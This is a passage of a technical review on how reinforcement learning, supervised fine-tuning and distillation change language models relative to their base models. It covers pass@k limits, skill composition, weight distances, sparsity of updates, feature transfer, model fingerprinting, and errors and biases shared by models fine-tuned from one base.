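Suppose a base model solves each of two problems on 2% of attempts. It then has a 99% chance of solving each problem at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256). If RL raises the rate to 60% on the first problem but lowers it to zero on the second, the average success rate on a single attempt rises from 2% to 30%, while average pass@256 falls from 99% to 50%. RL would have made the model more useful but reduced the number of problems it could solve.

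Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, and the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about nine points at 128 attempts. During one training run, accuracy on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell. (For programming and vision, the starting points were instruction-tuned models, so those results concern only what RL added.)

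Lucky guesses don't explain the result. The researchers checked 25 very hard grade-school problems that the base model had solved and found that it had produced a valid solution for 24. Guessing is much less likely to work in programming, where answers must pass a set of tests. The six RL algorithms they compared performed similarly. Distillation, by contrast, raised the share of problems solved at every number of attempts, which fits Venhoff and colleagues' finding that it adds mechanisms.

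Yue and colleagues also argue that the RL models' reasoning paths were already present in the base models, partly because the base model assigned them high probability. The probability analysis covered only two competition problems. They left open whether much longer RL would let a model outperform its base model even when both get many attempts at each problem. That question matters because they tested relatively modest RL runs on open models, and some developers now spend more on post-training than on pretraining.

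*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* provides partial support. Its 20-million-parameter model improved sharply on pass@16 early in RL, but the larger models' scores stayed nearly flat or fell slightly. Sixteen attempts is too few to find a model's limit, and all the models were small.

*Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports large gains from prolonged training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, including 14.7% in mathematics and 54.8% on logic puzzles. The gains show that RL can keep improving a model for a long time, but not whether it can take a pretrained model beyond its original limits, because training started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which was already a distilled reasoning model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) replies to Yue and colleagues more directly, arguing that RL can go beyond the base model when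 training follows a curriculum. Epoch AI has likewise argued that scaling RL lets models do some tasks they previously couldn't do with any amount of extra computation at answer time.

### Newly active attention heads

In *Thinking Sparks!*, the number of newly active attention heads depended on the training method. SFT and distillation added many heads, most of which stayed in the circuit. During RL, a few heads repeatedly entered and left the circuit as the reward rose and fell. Despite the newly active heads, the paper concludes that RL mainly makes better use of existing pathways, which is close to Yue and colleagues' view.

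Switching off the new heads had mixed effects even in distilled models. In a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model, it reduced the score on a 30-question competition from 30% to 26.6%, a difference of about one question. In the 7-billion-parameter version, it raised the score from 40% to 53.3%. A head can therefore become active during training without being necessary for the model's improved reasoning.

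### New combinations of old skills

Better evidence for new ability comes from models that learn to combine skills. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) used invented rules for transforming strings, so the task couldn't have appeared in the model's pretraining data. They first ensured that the model had learned individual functions such as $f$ and $g$, then used RL to teach it to apply one function to the output of another.

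With RL, the model learned to combine functions in ways it hadn't seen in training, including chains of more than two. The skill also transferred to a different task if the model already knew that task's basic operations. Next-token training on the same data produced none of these results. In a comment on the paper, Yuan and colleagues add that RL's advantage in pass@k may shrink on easy problems but grows dramatically on hard ones. Yue and colleagues would have expected the base model to catch up on hard problems too.

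Other studies suggest that models learn to combine skills only when the training problems require it. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models with RL on separate mathematical skills and excluded any problem that needed both. The models often scored above 69% on each skill but usually failed when they had to combine them. *Composition-RL* (2026) instead trained models on pairs of problems in which the second required the answer to the first, then tested them on chains of three. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 69%, compared with 40% after RL on ordinary problems, and a 30-billion-parameter model scored 78%, compared with 58%. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improved the individual skills, but training on individual skills could leave a model unable to combine them.

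In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied a game in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. After RL, it could handle more numbers than in training and build expressions with unfamiliar structures, so length alone doesn't explain the gains. Some structures remained difficult even when they had no more levels of calculation than others it had mastered.

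It is debatable whether a new combination of old skills is a new ability. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and the base model gets each one right 30% of the time. If the steps are independent, it solves the whole problem about six times in a million attempts, so 1,000 attempts would almost certainly all fail. If RL raises the success rate on each step to 95%, the model solves the problem about 60% of the time. This looks like a new ability on pass@1000, although the model has only become more reliable at steps it could already do.

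Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) make a similar argument in *Select and Improve*, using an unfamiliar arithmetic system. They trained a small Qwen chat model to work forwards from the starting value, backwards from the result, or both, on problems of two to five steps, then applied RL on problems of six to nine steps. Models trained on only one strategy levelled off at about 50% or 60%, while a model trained on both reached at least 95%, mainly by learning which strategy suited each problem.

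Krishnamurthy and colleagues never saw RL invent a strategy the model lacked, but it did make known strategies more reliable on longer problems. They regard skill composition as a case of this improvement. In OMEGA, accuracy likewise stayed near zero in most settings when problems required a qualitatively new strategy. These training runs were small and controlled, so they don't rule out that much larger ones would discover new strategies.

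What RL adds also depends on what the model learned before it. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) used synthetic problems to control every training stage. RL could extend a skill to an unusual context only if the model had seen at least a little of that context in pretraining. On the hardest unfamiliar problems, splitting a fixed amount of compute between midtraining and RL gave 10.8% better results than using it all for RL.

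The studies of composition measured success on tasks, so they don't show what changed inside the models. A model could combine two skills by feeding the output of one existing circuit into another, much as the circuits for two-step arithmetic reused edges from those for single operations. The features would then persist while their connections changed. Errors in the old skills could also persist. Rewarding correct final answers corrects such an error only if it causes wrong answers on the training problems, so models trained with RL on the same kinds of problems could share errors that don't cause wrong answers on those problems.

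## How close fine-tuned models stay to their base, compared with unrelated models

Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so a fine-tuned model may resemble its base simply because it hasn't moved far. Researchers can measure the distance directly. If $W_0$ is a weight matrix before training and $W_1$ is the same matrix afterwards, the relative distance is

$$r = \frac{\lVert W_1 - W_0\rVert_F}{\lVert W_0\rVert_F},$$

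where the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A score of zero means no change. Two matrices of equal norm with uncorrelated entries would score about $\sqrt{2}$, or 1.41, which is roughly what to expect from two separately pretrained models.

### Why fine-tuning moves so little

Fine-tuned models stay close to their base partly because each training step is small. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains that Adam, the usual training algorithm, changes each weight by an amount that depends mostly on the learning rate and much less on the size of the gradient. At a learning rate of 0.000003, a thousand steps could move a weight by about 0.003 if they all went in the same direction, or closer to 0.0001 if their directions were random.

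In RL, the model learns from its own answers. Suppose it gives a wrong answer 60% of the time, correct answer B 30% of the time and correct answer C 10% of the time. RL that rewards correct answers raises B and C in proportion, towards 75% and 25%. SFT on examples that contain only C pushes the model towards C alone. Both models end up always correct, but the KL divergence from the original is 0.92 after RL and 2.30 after SFT. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, prove for a simplified setting that RL converges to the always-correct distribution closest to its starting point.

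Many RL recipes also penalise the model for leaving its starting distribution. They maximise

$$\mathbb{E}[R] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\Vert\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $R$ is the reward, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is usually the model before RL. The penalty seems to matter less than one might expect. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with and without it, and 69.8% and 68.8% of the stored weights stayed the same.

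### Few dimensions and a shared basin

Before chat models were common, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, measured how many numbers fine-tuning needs to adjust. They froze the pretrained weights $\theta_0$, chose a random projection $P$ and trained only a short vector $z$:

$$\theta = \theta_0 + P(z).$$

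The intrinsic dimension is the length of the shortest $z$ that reaches 90% of ordinary fine-tuning's accuracy. If ordinary fine-tuning reaches 85%, for example, the target is 76.5%. RoBERTa-Large, a language model with hundreds of millions of weights, needed about 207 numbers to recognise paraphrased sentences and 774 to recognise equivalent questions. The intrinsic dimension fell as pretraining progressed and tended to be lower in larger models.

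*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme result, in which training 13 numbers with RL brought a Qwen2.5 model to 91% on grade-school mathematics problems. SFT needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to perform as well. Like program length, these counts measure how much information fine-tuning has to add. They don't limit how far the weights move, because even one trained number can change the weights by a large amount.

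Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, studied where fine-tuned image-recognition networks end up relative to one another. They mixed the weights of two trained networks in varying proportions,

$$\theta(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_1 + \alpha\,\theta_2,$$

and tested each mixture. If the mixtures perform well for every $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the two networks lie in the same basin, a connected region of low loss. If performance drops partway, a barrier separates them.

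Networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights had no barrier between them, while networks trained from scratch did, even when they started from identical random weights. Fine-tuned networks therefore stay close because of what pretraining does to the weights, not just because they share a starting point. On a set of clip-art images, the distance between two fine-tuned networks was 178, compared with 822 for two trained from scratch.

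Features can change substantially even when models share a basin. Neyshabur and colleagues compared features using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which scores the similarity of two sets of activations from 0 to 1. After fine-tuning on chest X-rays, a network's similarity to its pretrained starting point was 0.46 in the first block of layers and 0.05 in the last. Two networks fine-tuned from the same starting point were more alike, at 0.82 and 0.16, probably because they had learned the same new task. Two networks trained from scratch scored 0.01 and 0.04 in those blocks.

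For language models, the evidence is mixed. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of methods for combining models' weights, calls shared pretrained weights the most important condition for avoiding barriers. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) found that barriers between models fine-tuned with low-rank adaptation (LoRA) grew with training time but stayed below 0.35, even when the models were heavily overfitted. But *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) cites earlier work in which language models fine-tuned from the same starting point reached different basins because of training noise alone. In its own tests, longer pretraining sometimes made fine-tuning less stable. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the basin widens during pretraining, which would suggest the opposite. These results could both be right, because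 *The Butterfly Effect* disturbed models during fine-tuning, while the other study added noise to finished weights.

### Distances after SFT and RL

Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026), in *GRRR*, measured relative weight distances for 29 training steps in publicly released models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Six of the model families show the range:

| Base model | Base to SFT | SFT to RL or DPO | Base directly to RL |
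|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.29 | 0.002 | – |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.002 | – |
| MiMo-7B | 0.189 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.038 | 0.007 | – |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (Eurus) | 0.024 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.019 | 0.001 | – |

Even the largest distance is well below 1.41. If the change is at right angles to the original weights, $r = 0.29$ leaves a cosine similarity of about 0.96 between the old and new matrices. MiMo gives the clearest comparison of methods because its SFT and RL models share a base, and SFT moved the weights almost 100 times as far as RL did.

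The size of the gap depends on the training data and settings as well as the method. Another SFT model in the study moved only 0.006, slightly less than Mistral moved during DPO. Mukherjee and colleagues found that SFT on a model's own correct answers left 91% of its stored weights unchanged, compared with about 7% for DPO on unfamiliar answers. RL updates seem to be small mainly because the model trains on text close to what it already writes.

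Two RL models in *GRRR* appear to have moved much further, by about 0.08, but the comparison may have used the wrong starting points. Qi and colleagues list the post-trained Qwen3-14B as the start of one model and Qwen3-8B-Base as the start of the other. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead lists Qwen3-14B-Base and the post-trained Qwen3-8B. If *The Path Not Taken* is right, most of the 0.08 is the distance between Qwen's base models and their post-trained versions. That would also explain why Qi and colleagues found the 14-billion-parameter model's SFT and RL updates nearly identical in size and direction, since both would include the same difference between the base and post-trained models.

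The Olmo 3 distances are consistent with Heidari and colleagues' finding that the family's evaluation-awareness direction changed during SFT and hardly changed afterwards.

### What kind of change it is

Qi and colleagues also examined how each weight matrix changed. Singular value decomposition breaks a matrix into routes, each of which reads one direction in the activations and writes another with a certain strength:

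$$W_0 = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top.$$

Here route $i$ reads from direction $v_i$ and writes to direction $u_i$, and its strength is the singular value $\sigma_i$. Fine-tuning can change a route's strength, connect existing reading directions to different writing directions, or use directions outside the original set.

The list of strengths barely changed, with a cosine similarity above 0.9999 for every step. Removing the changes in strength from the fine-tuned models shifted scores on mathematics benchmarks by no more than 4.3 points in 24 of the 25 cases where training had helped. The paper concludes that post-training mostly reorganises how the model uses pretrained structure.

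This is compatible with the rewiring that circuit studies report, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. A matrix with thousands of routes has millions of possible connections between them, so even a random update would consist almost entirely of changed connections. In most of the models, removing an equally large random part of the update did as little harm. Features could also change while the strengths stay the same, since rotating all of a matrix's reading directions can leave every strength unchanged.

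The exception was the 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, where removing the changes in strength lowered the score by 20.3 points. The model then wrote "Wait" 172 times per answer instead of 46 and often did not finish. Distillation had therefore changed how strongly some existing routes operate, and the model needed this change to stop reconsidering.

*ISO* (2026) finds a larger difference between RL and distillation. Of two models trained from Qwen2.5-14B, the RL model's singular values stayed several orders of magnitude closer to the base model's than the distilled model's did. The two papers can be reconciled because a few very large singular values dominate the cosine that Qi and colleagues used, so it can stay near 1 while many smaller ones change.

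### Whether RL updates are sparse

Mukherjee and colleagues compared public models before and after RL and found that 68.5% to 96% of the weights had not changed, whereas SFT left only 6% to 15% unchanged. The RL updates were spread across many layers and were nearly full-rank, meaning that they affected almost every possible direction in each matrix.

Much of this sparsity comes from rounding. Models usually store weights in bfloat16, a format that keeps only about eight significant binary digits. A weight near 0.01 can change only in jumps of about 0.00006, so rounding erases a single update of 0.000003. Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their training in a more precise format and got equally good models with no sparsity. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) likewise found that updates to a 30-billion-parameter model become sparse only when the software converts the weights to bfloat16.

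Zhu and colleagues repeated the count of unchanged weights with a tolerance that scales with each weight's size. By this measure, RL left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged, and SFT left 0.6% to 18.8% unchanged. RL still makes smaller changes than SFT, but it leaves most weights untouched only in the rounded copy.

The researchers also compared five RL models trained from one distilled model with different data and algorithms. In a typical matrix, about 58% of the weights changed by either of two runs were changed by both, compared with about 43% expected by chance. Runs that start from the same model therefore tend to change the same weights. When the researchers scrambled the coordinates of some layers before training, the overlap in those layers fell to chance, which they take as evidence that the pretrained structure steers the updates.

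Rounding could produce the same pattern. Changes to small weights are less likely to be rounded away, and two models that start from the same weights have their small weights in the same places. Scrambling the coordinates moves the small weights, so the overlap would disappear under either explanation. Repeating the comparison on unrounded weights would distinguish the two explanations.

### When small changes matter

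The size of the change in a model's weights is a poor guide to how much its behaviour changes. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, then tested its earlier abilities. At equal performance on the new task, models trained with reinforcement learning forgot less than models trained with supervised fine-tuning. In a small image-recognition experiment that reproduced this difference, KL divergence from the original model on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of weight change explained 34% to 58%. For the language models, KL divergence explained 71% of the variation.

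KL divergence may not reflect how much fine-tuning changes circuits. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that RL preserved more of the base model's circuit and earlier abilities than SFT did, even though the RL model had the larger KL divergence. The two methods were similar while the models had learned little of the new task, and SFT began to reorganise the circuit heavily only at high performance.

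According to *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026), the reasoning gains from RL come mainly from the single strongest direction in each weight matrix's update, although that direction makes up a small part of the total change.

Low-rank training is another case where training few parameters does not necessarily mean a small change. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) compared the strongest singular vectors of fine-tuned matrices with the singular vectors of the pretrained matrices. Models fine-tuned with LoRA had "intruder dimensions", strong directions unlike any in the original matrix, while ordinary fine-tuning slightly adjusted the existing strong directions. A Llama 2 7B model trained with LoRA at the very high rank of 2,048 also had no intruder dimensions. These results are not direct evidence of new features, because an intruder dimension is new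 to one matrix but may still read or write a feature that the model already had elsewhere.

It is still unclear how much further training would break the resemblance to the base. Among Zhu and colleagues' models, RL for more than 3,000 steps on varied tasks left about 38% of weights unchanged, compared with 54% for a mathematics-only run from the same start. Mukherjee and colleagues saw the unchanged share level off near 80% in one run, and found 86% in DeepSeek-R1-Zero after more than 8,000 steps, though their looser tolerance raises such figures. The kind of data also matters. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* found sharper forgetting when the new data differed more from the old. Ordinary chat training can sometimes be enough to break direct transfer, as with Gemma v1 2B, whose base dictionary failed on its chat version. To find a threshold, researchers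 would need to continue training one model on data increasingly different from its original data and test the base model's probes and dictionaries at regular intervals.

### What separately trained models share

A feature found in both a base model and its chat version may not have been inherited, because separately trained models can learn similar features from similar text. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, tested this with pairs of models of different sizes. They learned an affine map, a matrix multiplication plus a constant shift, from one model's residual stream to the other's:

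$$h_B \approx h_A P + b.$$

They trained a map in each direction to reproduce the other model's activations on the same text, and also rewarded the two maps for undoing each other. To test the result, they ran text through the first part of one model, applied the map and finished in the other. The table gives the next-token loss:

| Models | Smaller alone | Larger alone | Smaller, then larger | Larger, then smaller |
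|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

The hybrids could still predict text, so the maps carried over a good deal of information. But only one hybrid came close to the smaller model's loss, and the others were clearly worse than both of the models they combined.

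The same maps can also transfer probes, steering vectors and SAEs between models. A probe trained on the 70-million-parameter Pythia classified the larger Pythia's mapped activations about as accurately as one trained on the larger model itself. Steering vectors that change the language of an answer transferred well for some languages and poorly for others. An SAE transferred from Gemma 2 2B to 9B left 42% of the variance unexplained, compared with 21% before the transfer. For the Pythia pair, starting from a transferred SAE reduced the compute needed to train a new one to high accuracy by 30% to 50%.

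The models in each pair came from the same developer and were trained on the same data, so these results are weak evidence about unrelated model families. Jiralerspong and Bricken's crosscoder for Llama and Qwen is better evidence. It found few latents fully exclusive to one model, although its bias towards shared latents may explain part of that result.

These methods all learn a map between the two models. Suppose one model represents truth along direction $a$ and a second, separately trained model represents it along an unrelated direction $c$. The map can turn $a$ into $c$, so the models share the feature up to that map. Without it, a probe for $a$ would be useless in the second model, because two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space typically have a cosine of only about ±0.016.

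A base model and its descendants also usually represent a feature with the same direction in activation space. Du and colleagues' truth probe, trained on the base model, worked on the chat model without any mapping between their activation spaces, and the base model's backtracking direction was similar to the distilled model's. Shared training data could explain why both models have a feature, but it can't easily explain why they use the same direction for it. The evidence for inheritance is therefore strongest when a direction carries over without a mapping.

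A study needs a control when its method learns separate directions for each model, as crosscoders do. The researchers could apply the same method to a second model of the same size, trained on the same data from a different random start. Only similarity beyond the level found with this second model would be due to the common base.

### Tracing descendants from their weights

Developers rely on this inherited similarity to check whether someone has copied their model. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) describes several fingerprinting methods. HuRef computes quantities from the attention weights, AWM matches layers and compares their weights using CKA, and PDF correlates simple statistics of the weights across layers. REEF compares the models' internal representations instead.

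*Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) fingerprints models using only the singular values of one type of matrix in the MLP layers. The fingerprints were highly similar between related models and clearly different between unrelated ones. The similarity between related models fits Qi and colleagues' finding that singular values stayed nearly constant after both SFT and RL.

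*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) reports that its fingerprinting method can still identify a model's base after continued training, and even after conversion to a mixture-of-experts model. The paper uses the method to suggest that Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE derives from Qwen2.5-14B, which Huawei has denied. This case can't validate the method because nobody outside Huawei knows the right answer, so models with documented histories are better tests.

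Fingerprints are also limited as evidence about features, because their designers look for whatever changes least in training. A match can show that two models have a common ancestor even if fine-tuning has changed many of the features that affect behaviour. For example, a method based on singular values would give the same result if every reading direction in a matrix had rotated.

Swapping layers tests whether the parts of two models still work together. Dumas and colleagues swapped chat layers into base Gemma 2 2B without a map between the two models, and behaviour shifted smoothly from base to chat as they replaced more layers. With half the layers replaced, the hybrid followed instructions but kept the base model's blunt style. The chat layers could evidently use the base layers' outputs, and the reverse. Chen and colleagues' hybrids needed a learned map for this, and most still performed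 worse than either original model.

Dumas and colleagues report this only in a footnote, without measurements. Heavier training may also reduce compatibility, since Hu and colleagues' hybrid of a distilled reasoning model and its base barely reasoned. Measuring the loss after each swap, in several pairs of models with known weight distances, would show how much fine-tuning it takes to make the parts incompatible.

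## Errors and biases shared by models fine-tuned from one base

Models fine-tuned from one base keep many of its directions and circuit components, but they don't necessarily keep its errors. An error depends on how a model uses its representations, and fine-tuning can change that without changing the features. Claim 4, that these models make the same errors, therefore needs its own evidence, most of which comes from comparing models' answers.

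### From shared features to shared errors

Suppose someone describes a wild mushroom and asks a chat model whether it is safe to eat. The mushroom is poisonous, but the model says yes. The mistake could have any of three causes:

- The model has no feature that separates the poisonous species from a similar edible one.
- It recognises the poisonous species, but the circuits that produce the answer don't use this information.
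- It recognises the species and uses the information, but it has learned to associate the species with being edible.

Fine-tuning can correct a wrong association or connect an unused feature to the answer, much as chat training seems to have done for refusal. Neither requires a new feature. An error caused by a missing feature is harder to fix, because the model first has to learn the distinction from examples that contain it.

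If a base model lacks a feature needed for an answer, the models fine-tuned from it will tend to make the same mistake unless one model's fine-tuning data supplies the feature. If the base model has the feature but doesn't use it, one developer's data may connect it to the answer while another's doesn't, so the fine-tuned models would make different errors despite having the same features.

The base model seems to limit what fine-tuning can easily teach. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) compares how linearly base models encode 17 kinds of factual relation with how well the models generalise on each relation after fine-tuning. Across ten models, the correlation averaged about 0.87. Models fine-tuned from the same base may therefore struggle with the same relations, although the result doesn't rule out teaching them with more or better data.

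### Measuring agreement beyond chance

Let two models err on shares $e_1$ and $e_2$ of the items in a test, and let them both err on a share $e_{12}$. If their errors were independent, they would both err on $e_1e_2$ of the items. The excess error agreement is $e_{12}-e_1e_2$, and dividing it by the spread of each model's errors gives a correlation:

$$\rho = \frac{e_{12}-e_1e_2}{\sqrt{e_1(1-e_1)\,e_2(1-e_2)}}.$$

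If two models each err on 20% of items and their errors are independent, both will err on 4% of items. If they instead err together on 14%, the excess is 10 percentage points and the correlation between their errors is $0.10/0.16 = 0.625$.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, describe a related measure called error consistency. It starts from the share of items on which both models are right or both are wrong, $c_{\text{obs}}$, and compares it with the share expected by chance:

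$$k=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}, \qquad c_{\text{exp}}=(1-e_1)(1-e_2)+e_1e_2.$$

In the example, both models are right on 74% of items and both are wrong on 14%, so $c_{\text{obs}}$ is 0.88. The agreement expected by chance is 0.68, so $k$ is again 0.625. The two measures always match when the models are equally accurate.

Correlated errors make voting less useful. If three models each err on 20% of items independently, a majority vote errs on $3(0.2)^2(0.8)+(0.2)^3$, or 10.4%. If their errors are identical, the vote errs on 20%, so the extra models add nothing. If the models behave identically on a random 62.5% of items and independently on the rest, each pair's errors have a correlation of 0.625 and the vote errs on 16.4%, so voting reduces the error rate by less than half as much as it would with independent models.

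A positive correlation between two models' errors doesn't imply a common base, because some questions are harder for all models. Suppose two unrelated models each err on 5% of the easy half of a test and 35% of the hard half, with independent errors within each half. Each model errs on 20% of the test, but both err on the same question 6.25% of the time, rather than the 4% expected if their errors were independent across the whole test. This is a correlation of 0.14. To isolate the effect of a common base, researchers have to compare models that share a base with unrelated models of similar accuracy on the same questions. Ideally, the unrelated models would also have the same pretraining data.

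### Two bases and two instruction datasets

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested whether a model's biases depend more on its base or on its fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, separately on two instruction datasets, Tulu 2 and Flan. Tulu 2 consists of user-assistant conversations, while Flan covers more than 1,000 language tasks in a question-and-answer format. The researchers reduced Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000 to match the size of Tulu 2. They trained 12 models with high-rank LoRA, using three random seeds for each of the four combinations of base model and dataset.

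They then measured 32 cognitive biases, tendencies that lead people away from consistent or logical decisions. Each test compares a model's answers to a neutral prompt and to one designed to trigger the bias. In the neutral prompt for anchoring, they asked the model what share of some testing equipment to allocate to a new procedure. In the other prompt, they first asked whether it intended to allocate more than 74%. A score near 1 means the model shifts in the direction people usually do, a score near −1 means the opposite, and zero means no consistent shift.

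The scores for individual seeds show how strongly the base matters for some biases and how little it settles others:

| Bias | OLMo, Tulu 2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu 2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging valid arguments by whether they are believable | −0.14, −0.26, −0.20 | −0.31, −0.31, −0.06 | 0.09, 0.10, 0.06 | 0.09, 0.11, 0.11 |
| Framing | 0.66, 0.32, 0.60 | 0.58, 0.46, 0.36 | 0.14, 0.22, 0.04 | −0.06, 0.09, 0.29 |
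| Preferring the status quo | −0.53, −0.44, 0.27 | 0.02, 0.03, −0.02 | 0.04, −0.04, −0.06 | −0.01, 0.05, 0.52 |

On valid arguments, all six OLMo models have negative scores and all six T5 models have positive ones, regardless of which dataset they were fine-tuned on. The researchers included this bias because the developers' own fine-tuned models differed on it, which made a difference between OLMo and T5 more likely here. Preference for the status quo is much less predictable. Among the three OLMo models trained on Tulu 2, changing only the seed moved the score from −0.53 to 0.27.

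To compare whole patterns, Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's scores as a vector and asked whether the vectors group better by base or by instruction data. The silhouette score compares each model's average distance to its own group, $a$, with its average distance to the other group, $b$:

$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}.$$

It ranges from −1 to 1, and higher values mean tighter, better separated groups. The k-means algorithm in the table forms two groups without using information about how the models were made.

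| Grouping | OLMo and T5, 32 bias scores | OLMo and T5, 6,000 scenario scores | Llama 2 and Mistral, scenario scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| By base model | 0.104 | 0.066 | 0.096 |
| By instruction data | 0.028 | 0.034 | 0.014 |
| K-means | 0.104 | 0.052 | 0.089 |
| Random | 0.014 | 0.006 | −0.001 |

Grouping the models by base scored higher than grouping them by instruction data in every comparison, and also on two other measures of cluster quality. But the groups are loose. On the 32 bias scores, the average distance between models was 1.183 within a base and 1.327 across bases, about 12% more. The base is therefore a better predictor than the instruction data, but much of the variation among these models comes from neither, as the variation between seeds also suggests.

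The last column covers six fully fine-tuned models released by other groups, three based on Llama2-7B and three on Mistral-7B. Their instruction data came from Tulu 2 or from ShareGPT, a collection of user conversations. This check shows that the result isn't peculiar to LoRA or to OLMo and T5, but it provides little statistical confidence. Six models can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so even the best possible split would arise by chance one time in ten.

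OLMo and T5 differ in much more than their pretraining data, so the experiment doesn't show that the biases come from that data in particular. T5 is larger, has a separate encoder and decoder, and learned by filling in missing spans of text, whereas OLMo predicts text from left to right. The exact cause within the base matters less for shared blind spots, unless it is the architecture, because then unrelated models with the same architecture would share the biases too. Llama 2 and Mistral are much more alike in size and design, so the similar result for them makes architecture a less likely explanation.

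Some of the inherited tendencies were barely visible in the base models. On the test with valid arguments, T5 scored −0.03 before fine-tuning and 0.50 in its developers' fine-tuned version, while OLMo went from 0.04 to −0.32. Itzhak and colleagues describe this as a latent bias that fine-tuning brings out. A developer who tested only the base model would have missed it, even though models fine-tuned from the same base would probably develop it in the same direction.

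### Siblings compared with unrelated models

Bias scores are averages, so they don't show whether two models fail on the same questions. Yang and Chen (2026) measured this in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, which studies how much a developer can inflate a public leaderboard result by testing many variants of a model privately and submitting only the best one. The inflation depends on how similar the variants' errors are.

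One analysis of 395 models' answers to 28,659 questions from the Open LLM Leaderboard identified 12 families of siblings, each from one organisation and one base. The median correlation within families was 0.71. Between models from different organisations it was 0.50, rising to 0.60 when the models had similar accuracy. Comparing models of similar accuracy therefore removes nearly half of the gap.

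If both correlations held for models that err on 20% of items, two models fine-tuned from the same base would both err on about 15.3% of items, and two unrelated models of equal accuracy on about 13.6%, compared with 4% if their errors were independent. The common base would then add less than two percentage points to the joint errors, and most of the excess over 4% would exist without it.

Two features of the data could distort this comparison in opposite directions. The siblings came from the same organisation, so they probably shared fine-tuning data and methods as well as a base. Different organisations may also have started from the same base, which would make some of the supposedly unrelated models siblings.

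Yang and Chen also trained their own sibling models, varying the data, seeds and settings. They tested them on MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and GSM8K, which has grade-school mathematics problems. The table gives the median correlation between siblings, first with every question counted equally and then for the average of the two test scores. When questions are resampled, that average depends mostly on the mathematics test, which is smaller.

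| Base | Fine-tuning | Siblings | Questions counted equally | Average of test scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | DPO | 10 | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SFT with LoRA | 20 | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | SFT, all weights | 5 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | SFT with LoRA | 5 | 0.85 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT with LoRA | 20 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | SFT with LoRA | 20 | 0.73 | 0.52 |

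Models fine-tuned from the same base were more alike after DPO than after SFT, as one would expect, since DPO usually changes the weights much less. Among the 20 Qwen models trained with SFT, using the same data mixture raised the correlation by only about 0.01, so the base mattered far more than which of these mixtures was used. But all of the mixtures came from one instruction dataset, and more varied data might have had a larger effect.

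When the two test scores were averaged, these Qwen models, which share a base, had a correlation of 0.56 with one another. Their average correlations with two chat models from other families were only 0.37 and 0.21. Those two models weren't matched to the Qwen models for accuracy, so the gap overstates the effect of sharing a base.

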